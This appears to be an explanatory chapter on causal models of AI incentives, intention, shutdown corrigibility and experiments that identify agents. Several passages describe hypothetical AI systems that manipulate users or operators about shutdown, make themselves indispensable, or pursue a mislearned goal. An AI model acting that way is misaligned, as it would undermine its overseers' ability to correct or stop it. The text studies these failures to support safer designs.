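*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) extends the approach to other cases where the environment rewards interference with something delicate. The designer chooses a baseline action and trains the agent only on the effect its action has along permitted paths. Everything else behaves as it would under the baseline. If the baseline is calm posts and the path through opinions is forbidden, angry posts again score 9.

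### Why an incentive is not yet an intention

These incentives are properties of the decision problem, because their definitions refer only to optimal policies, not to a particular system. A recommender that picks posts at random faces the same incentive to influence opinions as one that picks them perfectly. A trained recommender might not act on this incentive, because it never discovered that angry posts get more clicks or because it learned a different goal from the one in the diagram, like the maze network that learned to head for red things instead of doors.

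An agent can also have an instrumental control incentive on a variable it doesn't intend to influence, even if it acts optimally. On a dry day, Mr Jones has this incentive on the amount of water used, because his utility would be 1 instead of 0.8 if the sprinkler used no water. But he doesn't run the sprinkler *in order to* use water.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that draws this distinction. Roughly, someone intends an outcome of their action if another action would have been just as good, had it been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he wouldn't start the fire if he were going to get it anyway. But he doesn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knows that he will, because he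 would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

The formal version compares the agent's policy π with an alternative policy π′. The agent intentionally causes an outcome if it belongs to a set of outcomes, each in specified circumstances, such that:

1. E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with those outcomes fixed as they would be under π];
2. no smaller set of outcomes or circumstances would satisfy the first condition.

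Mr Jones's policy is worth 0.86. Let π′ be the policy of never running the sprinkler. If green grass were guaranteed on dry days, π′ would be worth 1, so he intends the grass to be green on those days. If the sprinkler's usual water use were guaranteed on dry days, π′ would be worth only 0.16. Guaranteeing both outcomes would make π′ worth 0.86, which satisfies the first condition, but the second condition excludes the water use because green grass is enough by itself.

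Sets of outcomes are needed because people can have several reasons for an action. Alice might give to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to pay less tax, when no single benefit would have been enough. The probabilities and equations come from the agent's own beliefs. In a well-known philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. He didn't intend that death, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was.

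Ward and colleagues proved that intention and instrumental control incentives have the same graphical test, which is whether a chain of arrows runs from the decision through the outcome to utility. This links their definition of intention to the idea of an instrumental goal, but passing the test shows only that an intention is possible.

Ward and colleagues also gave a behavioural version for cases where nobody knows the system's beliefs or utilities. An experimenter fixes an outcome in advance and checks whether the system changes its policy. The two versions agree if the system would choose an optimal policy after *every* intervention and would change policy only when it strictly gains from the change. This is a strong assumption, and they say it is unclear how far it holds for language models.

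One of their cases is a program trained on levels of the video game CoinRun in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of the program, it carried on to the end of the level. By the behavioural test, it didn't intend to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many places did change course.

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, it told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it advised taking the aspirin. They took this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get help.

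A third case shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the extra sentence may have changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm. Adding words to a prompt to fix one outcome can also change other things that affect the answer, so a changed answer is weak evidence of intention unless the experimenter can rule out other explanations.

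Not everyone has adopted this definition. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a formal definition of intention in AI as still an open problem.

### Corrigibility and shutdown

In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues called an AI system *corrigible* if it accepts or helps with people's attempts to correct it or turn it off. Such a system must not try to deceive or manipulate its programmers, it should repair safety measures that break, and any new agents it creates must be corrigible too. The idea was widely discussed on the forums but had no agreed formal definition.

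Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, used causal influence diagrams to define a version of it for shutdown. Their *shutdown problem* contains this chain:

AI's first decision → Human's instruction → AI's second decision → Shutdown → Human's utility

The first decision is the AI's chance to influence the human, and the second is whether to obey. Shutdown is a separate node because an AI that wants to obey might still fail to stop, for example if it has already created other agents that won't stop. A utility of 0 marks an acceptable outcome for the human. A policy is *shutdown instructable* if it has three properties:

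- *Obedience*: if someone sets the instruction to "shut down", the system shuts down with probability 1.
- *Vigilance*: the human asks for shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, they should expect continuing to be worse than shutting down. (The AI's policy must ensure this.)
- *Caution*: shutting the system down would give the human an expected utility of at least 0.

Caution is there to stop a system from making itself indispensable, so that turning it off would be a disaster.

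Carey and Everitt proved that any shutdown instructable policy gives the human an expected utility of at least 0. Whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, the human asks for shutdown and the system stops. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The policy therefore does at least as well overall as always shutting down, which the caution condition requires to be worth at least 0.

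Suppose half of a chatbot's users enjoy talking to it (a utility of 1), half dislike it (−1), and shutdown has a utility of 0. A chatbot that doesn't manipulate people and always obeys has an expected utility of ½. Another chatbot manipulates each user into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite. Its expected utility is also ½, and Carey and Everitt call it *shutdown aligned* because it still shuts down for the users who dislike it. But if users came to care only about being obeyed, its expected utility would fall to −1.

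This example bears on a forum conjecture. In 2020 Alexander Turner proposed that people want corrigible systems because they are *non-obstructive*, meaning that people would do at least as well with the system on as off, even if their goals changed. Michael Dennis suggested in a comment that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve non-obstruction. Carey and Everitt partly confirmed this by proving that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change in the human's values and behaviour that preserves vigilance. The result doesn't require caution, so a non-obstructive system could still make itself indispensable.

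They then examined four ways to build such a system.

| Method | Idea | What the guarantee assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Compensate the system for being shut down, so that it gains nothing by avoiding it | Indifference keeps the human vigilant and the system able to obey; both instructions are always possible; shutdown never does harm |
| Causal indifference | Prepare for either instruction, ignoring any influence on which one comes | Indifference keeps the human vigilant and the system cautious; some obedient policy exists |
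| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Learn the human's values and act on them | The system comes to know those values and what the human can observe, and controls its own shutdown; the human never asks for shutdown needlessly |
| Constrained optimisation | Pursue any goal, subject to obedience, vigilance and caution | A policy with all three properties exists, and the system can identify it |

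The guarantees also differ in strength. Utility indifference ensures obedience only in situations that actually arise, and the third method guarantees shutdown alignment only.

Both kinds of indifference remove the instrumental control incentive on the human's instruction, but this may not be enough. In one of Carey and Everitt's counterexamples, an indifferent system manipulates the operator because doing so brings it extra reward, and the operator then sometimes fails to ask for shutdown when they should. The expected utility is −¼, which is worse than shutting down. This harm is a side effect, which an instrumental control incentive does not cover.

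Constrained optimisation avoids these failures by assuming that the system has the human's true utility function, which it needs to check vigilance and caution. But a designer who had that function could simply tell the system to maximise it. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this problem and hope that approximate methods will help, such as having AI advisers debate a plan or penalising irreversible actions. So far, the definition is more useful as a target for those methods than as instructions for building a system.

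Their definition also differs from Soares and colleagues' by leaving out intention. It covers what a policy does, which is easier to test, but it lets a system manipulate people about matters other than shutdown if the system also does enough good. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) gives a later definition, which requires agents not to *try* to prevent shutdown requests in specified circumstances and allows them to encourage shutdown if their own actions would lead to catastrophe.

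### Who drew the square?

All these results begin with a diagram in which someone has already marked the decisions and utilities, and the theory provides no way to determine whether the marking is correct. Suppose a clockwork timer replaces Mr Jones and runs the sprinkler every morning. If we draw the timer as a decision and green grass as its utility, the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on the grass. If we draw the timer as a chance node, there is no decision for which to define an incentive.

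The choice can be much harder with AI systems. In an *actor-critic* system, one component chooses actions and another scores them. The actor behaves as if it wants to control its environment, even though the single-decision test finds no such incentive. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised this case as an objection. Kenton and colleagues observed that researchers often assume a causal model without much justification, and that mistakes in the model can lead to mistakes about safety. They wanted experiments that would show which nodes are decisions and which are utilities.

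## Agents as systems that would adapt: the 2022 definition and its algorithm

In an August 2022 preprint, Kenton and colleagues proposed such experiments for identifying agents, which they defined as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

The definition is based on the idea that agents act for reasons. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a firm that sets its price to maximize profit. Suppose a café pays nothing for its coffee and sells 400 cups a day, less 100 for every pound it charges per cup. Its best price is £2, which brings in £400 a day. If customers became twice as sensitive to price, the café would sell nothing at £2, and its best price would be £1. An owner who knew about the change would presumably lower the price, and by this definition that makes the café an agent. If the price were £2 by accident and would stay there whatever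 customers did, the café would not be an agent, at least in its pricing.

The definition concerns changes of policy, not action. Mr Jones turns his sprinkler on and off with the weather, but a single policy produces both actions. Testing whether he is an agent requires changing what watering does, for example by planting grass that stays green without it. Watering on dry days would still be worth 0.86 to him, but never watering would now be worth 1. If he would stop watering once he knew this, he counts as an agent.

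### Variables for how things work

A *mechanised causal graph* adds variables for information that an ordinary causal model keeps in its equations, such as how grass responds to water. Each original variable, now called an object-level variable, gets a *mechanism variable* that describes how it depends on its object-level parents. The mechanism variable for the grass might take the values "needs water" and "stays green anyway". The mechanism variable for a decision is the policy.

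The graph can contain three kinds of arrow:

- from one object-level variable to another, as in any causal graph;
- from a mechanism variable to the one object-level variable it governs;
- from one mechanism variable to another.

Arrows between mechanisms are unusual, because causal modellers commonly assume that mechanisms are independent, so that changing one leaves the others alone. For example, countries differ in how much high ground they have, but the physical law relating altitude to temperature is the same in all of them. Agents are an exception. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues draw an arrow from the grass's mechanism to Mr Jones's policy, because he might water less if his grass needed less. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the independence assumption fails for an agent's policy, and that methods that rely on it may go wrong on data about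 people or AI systems in training.

The statistician A. P. Dawid had given each variable a parameter variable of this sort in 2002, but did not explore the possible arrows between the parameter variables. Hammond, Fox and others used such arrows to study games in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), which Kenton and colleagues cited before it came out. In those games the modeller has already labelled the decisions and utilities. Kenton and colleagues removed the labels and asked whether experiments could recover them.

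The two kinds of variable allow two kinds of intervention. Suppose a mouse lives through the same short episode many times and learns from one to the next. If someone moves the mouse during a single episode, they intervene on an object-level variable. The mouse had no warning, so its policy stays the same. If someone makes the floor icier in *every* episode, they intervene on a mechanism, and the mouse can adapt. In work on games, these are called post-policy and pre-policy interventions, because they come after or before the agents settle on their policies. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) adds cases in between, where only some agents can see an intervention.

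### The mouse on the ice

The main example in the preprint has three squares in a row, with the mouse in the middle one. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Finding the cheese is worth 1 to the mouse, and missing it is worth 0. The object-level graph is a chain:

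Choice → Position → Cheese found

The three mechanism variables are the mouse's policy, the iciness of the floor and the placement of the cheese.

A mouse that tries to go right can find the cheese in two ways. It can end up on the right when the cheese is there (0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675), or slip to the left when the cheese is on the left (0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025). Its total probability of finding the cheese is 0.70. For a mouse that tries to go left, the same calculation gives 0.30. The table shows the calculation for other floors and placements.

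| Chance of going where it intends | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Value of trying right | Value of trying left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.42 | Right |

The mouse's best choice reverses if the cheese is moved, or if the floor is so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way. The graph therefore has arrows from the cheese's placement and the floor's iciness to the mouse's policy.

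If *p* is the chance that the mouse goes where it intends and *q* is the chance that the cheese is on the right, the advantage of trying right is (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1). The best choice changes only when *p* or *q* crosses a half. In the last row of the table, the floor is icier than at the start, but a perfectly rational mouse doesn't change its choice. An experimenter who tried only small changes could wrongly conclude that the ice doesn't matter to the mouse.

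### Terminal edges

The policy responds to both the ice and the placement of the cheese, but the mouse presumably wants cheese and doesn't care where it ends up for its own sake. An experimenter can test this by making the cheese independent of the mouse's position, say by giving the mouse cheese in half of all episodes wherever it ends up. Trying right and trying left are then both worth 0.5, however icy the floor is, so the mouse has no reason to respond to the ice. It responded before only because its position affected whether it got the cheese.

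Kenton and colleagues use this idea to mark some arrows between mechanisms as *terminal edges*. Let V and W be object-level variables, and suppose that V's mechanism responds to W's mechanism. The arrow is terminal if two things are true:

1. V's mechanism can still respond to W's after an experimenter has stopped W from affecting its children, the variables that W's arrows point to.
2. V's mechanism never responds to W's once an experimenter has stopped V from affecting *its* children.

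The experimenter makes these cuts by changing the children's mechanisms so that the children no longer depend on their object-level parents. Because the cuts change mechanisms, an agent has the chance to find out about them.

The arrow from the ice to the mouse's policy fails condition 1, as the free cheese example showed. The arrow from the placement of the cheese passes it, because finding the cheese has no children in this graph and there is nothing to cut. This arrow also passes condition 2, so it is terminal. If the floor threw the mouse left or right at random, whatever it chose, the mouse would have no reason to care where the cheese was.

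Condition 2 excludes things that track the world but not for the sake of any result. Suppose a car's odometer automatically recalibrates when someone fits larger tyres. The tyres determine how turns of the wheel become distance travelled, and the odometer's calibration responds to that even if distance affects nothing else. But the calibration would also respond if nobody read the display, so the edge from tyres to calibration isn't terminal. *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a summary for general readers, describes terminal edges by condition 1 alone, which would make the odometer's edge terminal.

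### From experiments to a diagram

Algorithm 1 draws the mechanised graph and marks the terminal edges. For every ordered pair of variables, mechanisms included, the experimenter holds all the other variables fixed, sets the first variable to one value and then another, and checks whether the probabilities for the second change. If they change under at least one setting of the fixed variables, the algorithm draws an arrow from the first variable to the second.

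Holding every other variable fixed separates direct influences from indirect ones. In the mouse example, changing the iciness of the floor affects whether the mouse finds the cheese, but not once the experimenter has fixed the mouse's position, so there is no arrow from the ice to whether the mouse finds the cheese. The example has six variables and therefore 30 ordered pairs, of which seven get arrows: two in the object-level chain, three from mechanisms to the variables they govern, and two from the ice and the cheese placement to the policy.

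The algorithm then checks that the graph has the right form. For example, every object-level variable must have exactly one mechanism parent, and no arrow may run from an object-level variable to a mechanism. If the graph fails, the algorithm reports an error. Otherwise, it goes through the arrows between mechanisms and applies the two conditions for a terminal edge.

When a forum reader asked how much computation this would take, Zachary Kenton estimated that the time needed grows with the square of the number of variables, which is roughly how the number of pairs grows. But ruling out an arrow means trying every combination of values for the fixed variables, and 20 fixed variables with two values each have over a million combinations for one pair. Kenton and colleagues mention that there are faster methods that rely on further assumptions about the system.

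*Algorithm 2* turns the marked graph into a causal influence diagram, and the rules are short:

- if a variable's mechanism has an incoming terminal edge, the variable is a decision;
- if a variable's mechanism has an outgoing terminal edge, the variable is a utility;
- every other object-level variable is a chance variable;
- decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if a chain of terminal edges connects them, whichever way the edges point.

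The mouse's graph has one terminal edge, from the placement of the cheese to the policy. The algorithm therefore produces the diagram a person would have drawn, with the mouse's choice as a decision, finding the cheese as a utility, and position as a chance variable.

To see how the algorithm counts agents, suppose a second café opens across the road. Each now sells 200 cups, plus 100 for every pound on its rival's price and less 100 for every pound on its own. A café's best price is £1 plus half of its rival's price, so each policy depends on the other and the mechanisms form a loop. Kenton and colleagues allow such loops but assume that the system always has exactly one solution, which here is that both cafés charge £2. The only terminal edges run from each café's profit to its own policy. The edges in the loop aren't terminal, because a café would ignore its rival's price if that price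 didn't affect its own profit. The algorithm therefore finds two separate pairs of profit and policy, which it counts as two agents. If one owner bought both cafés and cared only about their combined profit, terminal edges would run from that one utility to both policies, and the algorithm would find a single agent with two decisions.

*Algorithm 3* works in the opposite direction, drawing the mechanised graph that a given influence diagram implies.

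### Theorem 1 and its assumptions

Theorem 1 is about systems that are games, meaning that they have decisions and utilities, each belonging to some agent. If such a system satisfies five assumptions, running Algorithm 1 and then Algorithm 2 recovers its true diagram, with every label correct.

1. *Agents are separate and connected.* Each agent has at least one decision and one utility. Every decision has a causal path to a utility of the same agent, that agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, and no two agents share a utility.
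2. *Agents are ideal.* After any set of mechanism interventions, every agent maximises expected utility in every situation where it has to decide. If there are several agents, each makes the best response to the others.
3. *Ties don't cause changes.* An agent with several equally good policies always picks the one that comes first in some fixed order.
4. *Only decisions adapt for the sake of their effects.* No other variable's mechanism has an incoming terminal edge.
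5. *The experimenter can do anything.* It is possible to make any variable depend on its parents by any deterministic rule.

The proof that the algorithms find every decision resembles the completeness proof for instrumental control incentives. By assumption 1, there is a path from the decision to one of the agent's utilities. The experimenter uses assumption 5 to make each variable on the path copy the one before it, so that a decision of 1 gives a utility of 1. By assumption 2, the agent chooses 1. The experimenter then reverses the last step, so that a decision of 1 gives a utility of 0, and the agent switches. Its policy therefore responds to the utility's mechanism, and still does after the experimenter cuts the utility off from any children. But if the experimenter cuts the decision off from its children, every policy is equally good, and by assumption 3 the agent doesn't switch. The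 edge from the utility's mechanism to the policy is terminal, so Algorithm 2 marks the decision.

The algorithm never mislabels a variable as a utility. If W isn't a utility and the experimenter has stopped it from affecting its children, changing W's mechanism can't change any agent's expected utility, so no ideal agent will respond.

Assumption 5 also lets the experimenter discover what an agent can observe, even if the agent's best policy ignores it. For example, Mr Jones's best policy ignores his newspaper. An experimenter can still impose a policy of watering only when the paper has come, which shows that the sprinkler can depend on the paper.

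Algorithm 2 will find a decision under weaker conditions, but it may then wrongly mark other variables as decisions. The graph must include the agent's utility, or a variable on the way to it, and the agent must care about that variable enough for it to shape the policy. Some available change to the variable's mechanism must also alter the best policy, and the experimenter must make this change in a way the agent can respond to.

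### What the theorem takes for granted

Theorem 1 assumes a system that already contains expected-utility maximisers and guarantees that the algorithms will find them. It does not show that any real-world system contains them, or that everything the algorithms label as an agent is one. According to MacDermott and colleagues, when one mechanism adapts to another, the first *may* belong to a decision and the second to a utility, and the criteria are exact only if the agents are ideal players.

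The proof that the algorithm never marks something as a decision when it isn't one relies on assumption 4, which is that nothing except a decision adapts for the sake of its effects. This assumption is very close to the definition of an agent. Anyone who doubts that adaptation is enough for agency will doubt assumption 4 for the same reason, so the theorem can't settle whether it is enough.

Assumption 2 requires agents to know about every change and to respond perfectly. Suppose the mouse has found cheese on the right so often that it has stopped trying the left. If someone moves the cheese, the mouse may keep going right for a long time, and an experimenter who stops early will find no arrow and no agent. The formal model doesn't include learning, since policies simply change when mechanisms do. Kenton and colleagues say that one should measure a policy only after learning has settled,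 and that complete precision would take infinitely many episodes. A negative result may therefore mean that the system isn't an agent, or that it is an agent that hasn't yet noticed the change.

A positive result also doesn't show whether an agent is seeking something or avoiding it. A mouse that is afraid of cheese would go to the side where the cheese is less likely to be. Its policy responds to the same mechanisms as the first mouse's, so the algorithms produce the same diagram for both. The diagram shows that the mouse's choices are about cheese, but telling whether it is trying to find the cheese or avoid it requires looking at which way the policy changes.

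The test also depends on knowing which variables are mechanisms. Ryan Carey, one of the researchers behind the work on incentives, raised this problem in a comment on Kenton and colleagues' forum post. He agreed that the test is simple once someone has sorted the variables into object-level variables and mechanisms. In a physical system, nobody has done this sorting, and it requires first knowing what counts as a policy. Carey thought the definition added some conceptual clarity but mostly showed how hard it is to identify agents.

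Tom Everitt replied that repetition can do the sorting, and pointed to an appendix that he thought deserved more prominence. It takes a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and gets a reward, like a gambler choosing between fruit machines. The derivation goes as follows:

1. Draw two rounds. In each, the choice affects the winnings, the machines' odds govern the winnings, and a policy governs the choice.
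2. Add arrows from the first round's choice and winnings to the second round's policy, because the gambler learns from experience.
3. Leave the first round's choice and winnings out of the graph. The odds used to affect the later policy by way of those winnings, so a direct arrow now runs from the odds to the policy.
4. Merge the two rounds' odds into one variable, and do the same with the two policies. Changing a merged variable means changing it in both rounds.

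The result is a mechanised graph with a terminal edge from the odds to the policy, and Algorithm 2 labels the choice a decision and the winnings a utility. This answer works well for systems that face the same problem repeatedly, but less well for a system that acts once or changes its policy halfway through an episode. Roman Leventov, another commenter, pointed out that people can change a policy because of a single event, and that others who know this will take it into account. An arrow would then run from an object-level variable to a mechanism, which the formalism does not allow.

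Leventov also objected to the claim that the algorithms discover agents from empirical data. He argued that a mechanism is a product of the modeller's imagination if nobody can intervene on it, or observe it except through the variable it governs. Kenton and colleagues partly agree. They advise modellers to include a variable only if it is clear how to measure and change it, and they apply this to mechanisms too. But assumption 5 requires extensive interventions. To test Mr Jones fully, for example, someone would have to make rain turn his grass brown and make sure he knew about it.

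Everitt defended the definition in the same discussion by saying that nobody can yet run an algorithm that lists all the agents in an environment, and that this was never the main purpose. The experiment is valuable because one *could* run it in principle, which gives people who disagree about a diagram something definite to disagree about. The preprint's examples fit this description, because it works them out on paper and does not test running systems. The definition does seem more useful for making disagreements definite than for detecting agents. Two people who disagree about whether a program is an agent can at least ask what it would do if its actions had different effects, and for many programs they can find out.

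### Beside the forum definitions

Kenton and colleagues wrote in their forum post that they were building on Dennett's intentional stance, and in the preprint that one could read their definition as either an elaboration of it or an alternative to it. Unlike Dennett's stance, the 2022 definition doesn't make agency depend on whether anyone finds it useful to treat a system as an agent, so Filan's objection about reading the source code doesn't apply. A neuroscientist who could predict the mouse's every step from its brain cells would also predict that it would change direction if someone moved the cheese. Observers still matter because they choose the variables in the graph.

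The definition also answers the triviality objection better than utility functions alone could. The twitching robot maximises some utility function, but it would twitch the same way even if its twitches had different effects, so it isn't an agent.

Kenton and colleagues point out that Orseau and colleagues' compression test can't work when there is very little behaviour to describe. The mouse's policy is either "left" or "right", and mentioning the cheese can't make that description shorter. But the mouse changes its policy when someone moves the cheese.

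Flint's test for an optimising system, in *The ground of optimization*, disturbs the system's state, whereas Kenton and colleagues' test for an agent changes what its actions do. Flint's square-root program passes his test. But if someone reverses the effect of each step, so that an instruction to subtract makes the computer add, the first estimate after 1 is 0.996 instead of 1.004, and the estimates drift down to 0. The program keeps issuing the same instructions, so it is part of an optimising system but is not an agent by itself. Kenton and colleagues' stricter test also identifies which part of a system is the agent, a question Flint had set aside.

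Ngo's six traits are much more demanding than the 2022 definition. A mouse that learned by trial and error would satisfy the definition without planning, caring about distant effects or knowing that it was part of the world. Kenton and colleagues say that Ngo had a far stronger kind of agency in mind, and that each trait leaves room for interpretation. Their own test has the narrower purpose of separating influence that a system is *trying* to have from influence that it merely has. Mr Jones's sprinkler may soak a neighbour's cat, but he isn't trying to soak it if he would water in the same way wherever the cat sat.

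The closest match is with Garrabrant, the MIRI researcher who described agency as time travel. In the mouse's graph, the object-level arrows run forwards in time from choice to position to cheese, while the arrows between mechanisms run back from the cheese and the ice to the policy. These arrows don't form a loop, because how cheese depends on position is a different variable from whether the mouse finds the cheese today. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) later applied this kind of graph to Newcomb's problem, one of the puzzles that had worried Garrabrant. Its graph has separate variables for the agent's policy and its decision.

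In the fruit-machine derivation, all influence runs forward in time. Earlier winnings shape later choices, and the backward arrow appears only when the modeller merges the rounds. Mr Jones might respond to the new grass without any earlier rounds, if a gardener told him about it and he worked out the rest. The real grass would then affect his policy only through his beliefs about it, as Carey pointed out about physical systems in general. Those beliefs were central to Garrabrant's account, but the mechanised graph doesn't need a variable for them, because assumption 2 ensures that they lead the agent to the best policy.

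## Hard cases for the definition: rocks, thermostats, trained networks and divided systems

### Rocks and thermostats

Suppose a rock rolls into a drainpipe and happens to fit it exactly, stopping the water as well as a plug would. Kenton and colleagues use a rock like this to distinguish agents from things that are optimal by accident. If the pipe had been wider, the rock would have been the same size and the water would have run round it. In the mechanised graph, no arrow runs from the pipe's effect on the water to the mechanism behind the rock's size, so the algorithms find no terminal edges and don't identify the rock as an agent.

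Few people would call the rock an agent, but a definition based only on what a system does can misclassify it. The rock does exactly what a perfect flow-reducer would do, so Orseau and colleagues' compression test might count it as an agent.

A thermostat is harder to classify. Suppose it switches a heater on whenever the room is below 20 degrees, and someone replaces the heater with a cooling unit. On a cold morning, the thermostat switches the unit on and leaves it on as the room gets colder. It isn't an agent by the 2022 definition. But if the designers had known about the cooling unit, they would probably have wired the thermostat the other way round. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent.

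Under the 2022 definition, a thermostat counts as an agent only if changing what its switch does would also change its policy. Correcting disturbances, such as by running the heater for longer when someone opens a window, isn't enough, because the same policy covers warm rooms and cold ones. This may seem odd, since correcting disturbances is what makes a thermostat a standard example of a very simple goal-directed system.

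Roman Leventov pointed out in his comments on Kenton and colleagues' forum post that most readers think of agents as physical systems, and that a system plus its creation process is a strange sort of object. Kenton and colleagues grant that considering the creation process may seem inconvenient, but they think it reveals an important fact, that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

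Their approach helps with the old forum dispute over what distinguishes a bottle cap from the earth's crust under a Holiday Inn, although they don't apply it there. It lets us ask what would have been different if the requirements had been different. Manufacturers would have made wider caps if bottles had wider necks, but the earth's crust would be the same even if hotels needed a different kind of ground.

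### Networks after training

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives rewards, and a training process adjusts the program so that rewarded actions become more likely. If the program is a neural network, training adjusts its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Engineers often freeze the weights after training.

Suppose the mouse on the ice is a network of this kind. It learns to go right and finds the cheese 70 per cent of the time. The engineers freeze its weights and then move the cheese so it is on the left nine times in ten. The network still goes right, and its success rate falls to 30 per cent. If they retrained it, it would learn to go left, and its success rate would return to 70 per cent. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the training process is an agent, but that the learned policy in general is not.

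The phrase "in general" allows exceptions. A network with a memory, trained on many different floors, might learn to try one side a few times and switch if it found no cheese. Its choices would then adapt to a change in the world while its weights stayed the same.

The verdict on frozen policies doesn't address some safety worries. A frozen network can pursue something competently and do a lot of harm, even if it would fail once its actions had different effects. Kenton and colleagues respond that the relevant system for detecting goal-directed behaviour often includes the process that created the network. But that process may have a different goal from the network. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a network is rewarded for reaching doors in a maze but learns to head for red things. The training process would adapt if the designers rewarded something else, so the test identifies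 reaching doors as the process's goal. That goal doesn't predict where the network will go in a maze with blue doors.

### Reflexes, ants and "proper agents"

When someone touches a hot stove, a spinal reflex pulls the hand away. The reflex would presumably still do this if heat suddenly became good for skin. In a comment on the forum post, Ryan Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a desire to save its queen.

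In a reply under Kenton and colleagues' post, Tom Everitt treated the reflex like the thermostat. He reasoned that natural selection would have given people different reflexes in another environment, so he saw this one as the result of "an agentic decision by evolution". He gave the same answer for the ant.

It is a stretch to call this a decision. Natural selection adapts creatures to the effects of their behaviour, but it falls far short of the ideal agents in Theorem 1, which choose the best policy after every change. We also can't test how humans would have evolved if touching hot objects were harmless, so the verdict rests on a thought experiment. Still, most people would agree that the reflex has a purpose and that this purpose didn't originate in the person's spinal cord.

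Everitt also proposed a narrower category, *proper agents*, for systems that are agents in themselves and don't merely inherit their agency from evolution, design or training. An ant probably wouldn't quite qualify, but a human would, because people can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. He called these ideas half-developed and didn't offer a formal definition.

MacDermott and colleagues later based the distinction on how quickly and by what method a system adapts. A species may grow warmer fur over many generations, whereas a person who notices the cold puts on a coat. The researchers borrow four categories from Dennett: Darwinian agents adapt by evolution, Skinnerian agents by experience, Popperian agents by planning, and Gregorian agents by learning from others. An experimenter could measure how fast a system adapts by changing mechanisms over different lengths of time.

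This can also distinguish Shah's two players of noughts and crosses. The one who reasons from the rules looks like a proper agent, while the one who plays from a lookup table would need someone to write a new table.

### Language models with frozen weights

In a language-model agent, a language model chooses actions, such as running a command, and reads the results. The model's weights usually stay frozen while it works, like those of the mouse network. But if a user warns the agent that a command it was about to run now deletes files, it may well choose a different one. Kenton and colleagues' worked examples don't include language models, so any verdict here is an inference from their definition and depends on what counts as the policy.

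If the policy is the rule, stored in the weights, that maps all of the model's input so far to an action, then the warning is one more observation. It doesn't change the model's policy, just as seeing rain doesn't change Mr Jones's. On this reading, the training process is an agent and the trained model is not.

However, the same argument would rule out people. One could describe a person as following a single fixed rule that turns their whole history into their next action. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because people would usually change their behaviour if they knew that its consequences had changed, and because they can easily be told so in ordinary language. A language model can be told just as easily. MacDermott and colleagues think that language models probably belong in the Gregorian category, partly because people can teach them things in the prompt. If being told is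 enough for a person to count as an agent, it is hard to see why it shouldn't be enough for a model. The agent would then be the model together with its *context*, the text it is working from.

Some recent systems make this reading easier to apply, because they store what they learn separately from the weights. *EvoBelief* (2026) describes a frozen language model with two external records. One covers the present situation, and the system clears it after each episode. The other holds what the system has learned about how the environment responds to its actions, and the system keeps it across episodes. This separation is close to the division between object-level variables and mechanisms. An experimenter could change how the environment works, then check whether the lasting record changes and whether the system's choices change accordingly.

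In other designs, the adaptation happens outside the language model. *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (2026) adds a small component that learns from feedback while the main model stays fixed. *MetaAct* (2026) turns feedback into a rule that blocks certain actions, whether or not the model would have avoided them. Systems like these could pass the test as a whole even if the language model inside them failed it.

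*Hell or High Water* (2025) tested a separate question, how well language-model agents adapt. It had them search more than four thousand functions for ones that would complete a task, then made some unavailable. The best models could often pick the right function, but when it stopped working they struggled to find another way to complete the task, even with far fewer functions to search. These were 2025 models, so the result is only weak evidence about newer ones. Theorem 1 assumes agents that respond perfectly, so it is also unclear how to score a system that notices a change but responds badly.

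A system can also change its plan for reasons unrelated to the effects of its actions. In an experiment in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers took the prompt from one decision and attached the start of the model's reasoning from another, which had ended in a different action. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave the action that belonged to the transplanted reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the action that belonged to the prompt 0.13 to 0.17. The transplanted text influenced the model's choice even though the actions' effects had not changed. A model that goes along with whatever it reads would also change its plan after a false warning.

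A better test would follow the two conditions for a terminal edge. The experimenter would first change what a command does, let the model discover the change by using the command, and see whether it switches to another command. They would then make the task succeed whatever the model did, and see whether the model stopped responding to changes in what commands do. Passing both parts would be good evidence that the model is an agent in that task, even with frozen weights.

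### An actor and its critic

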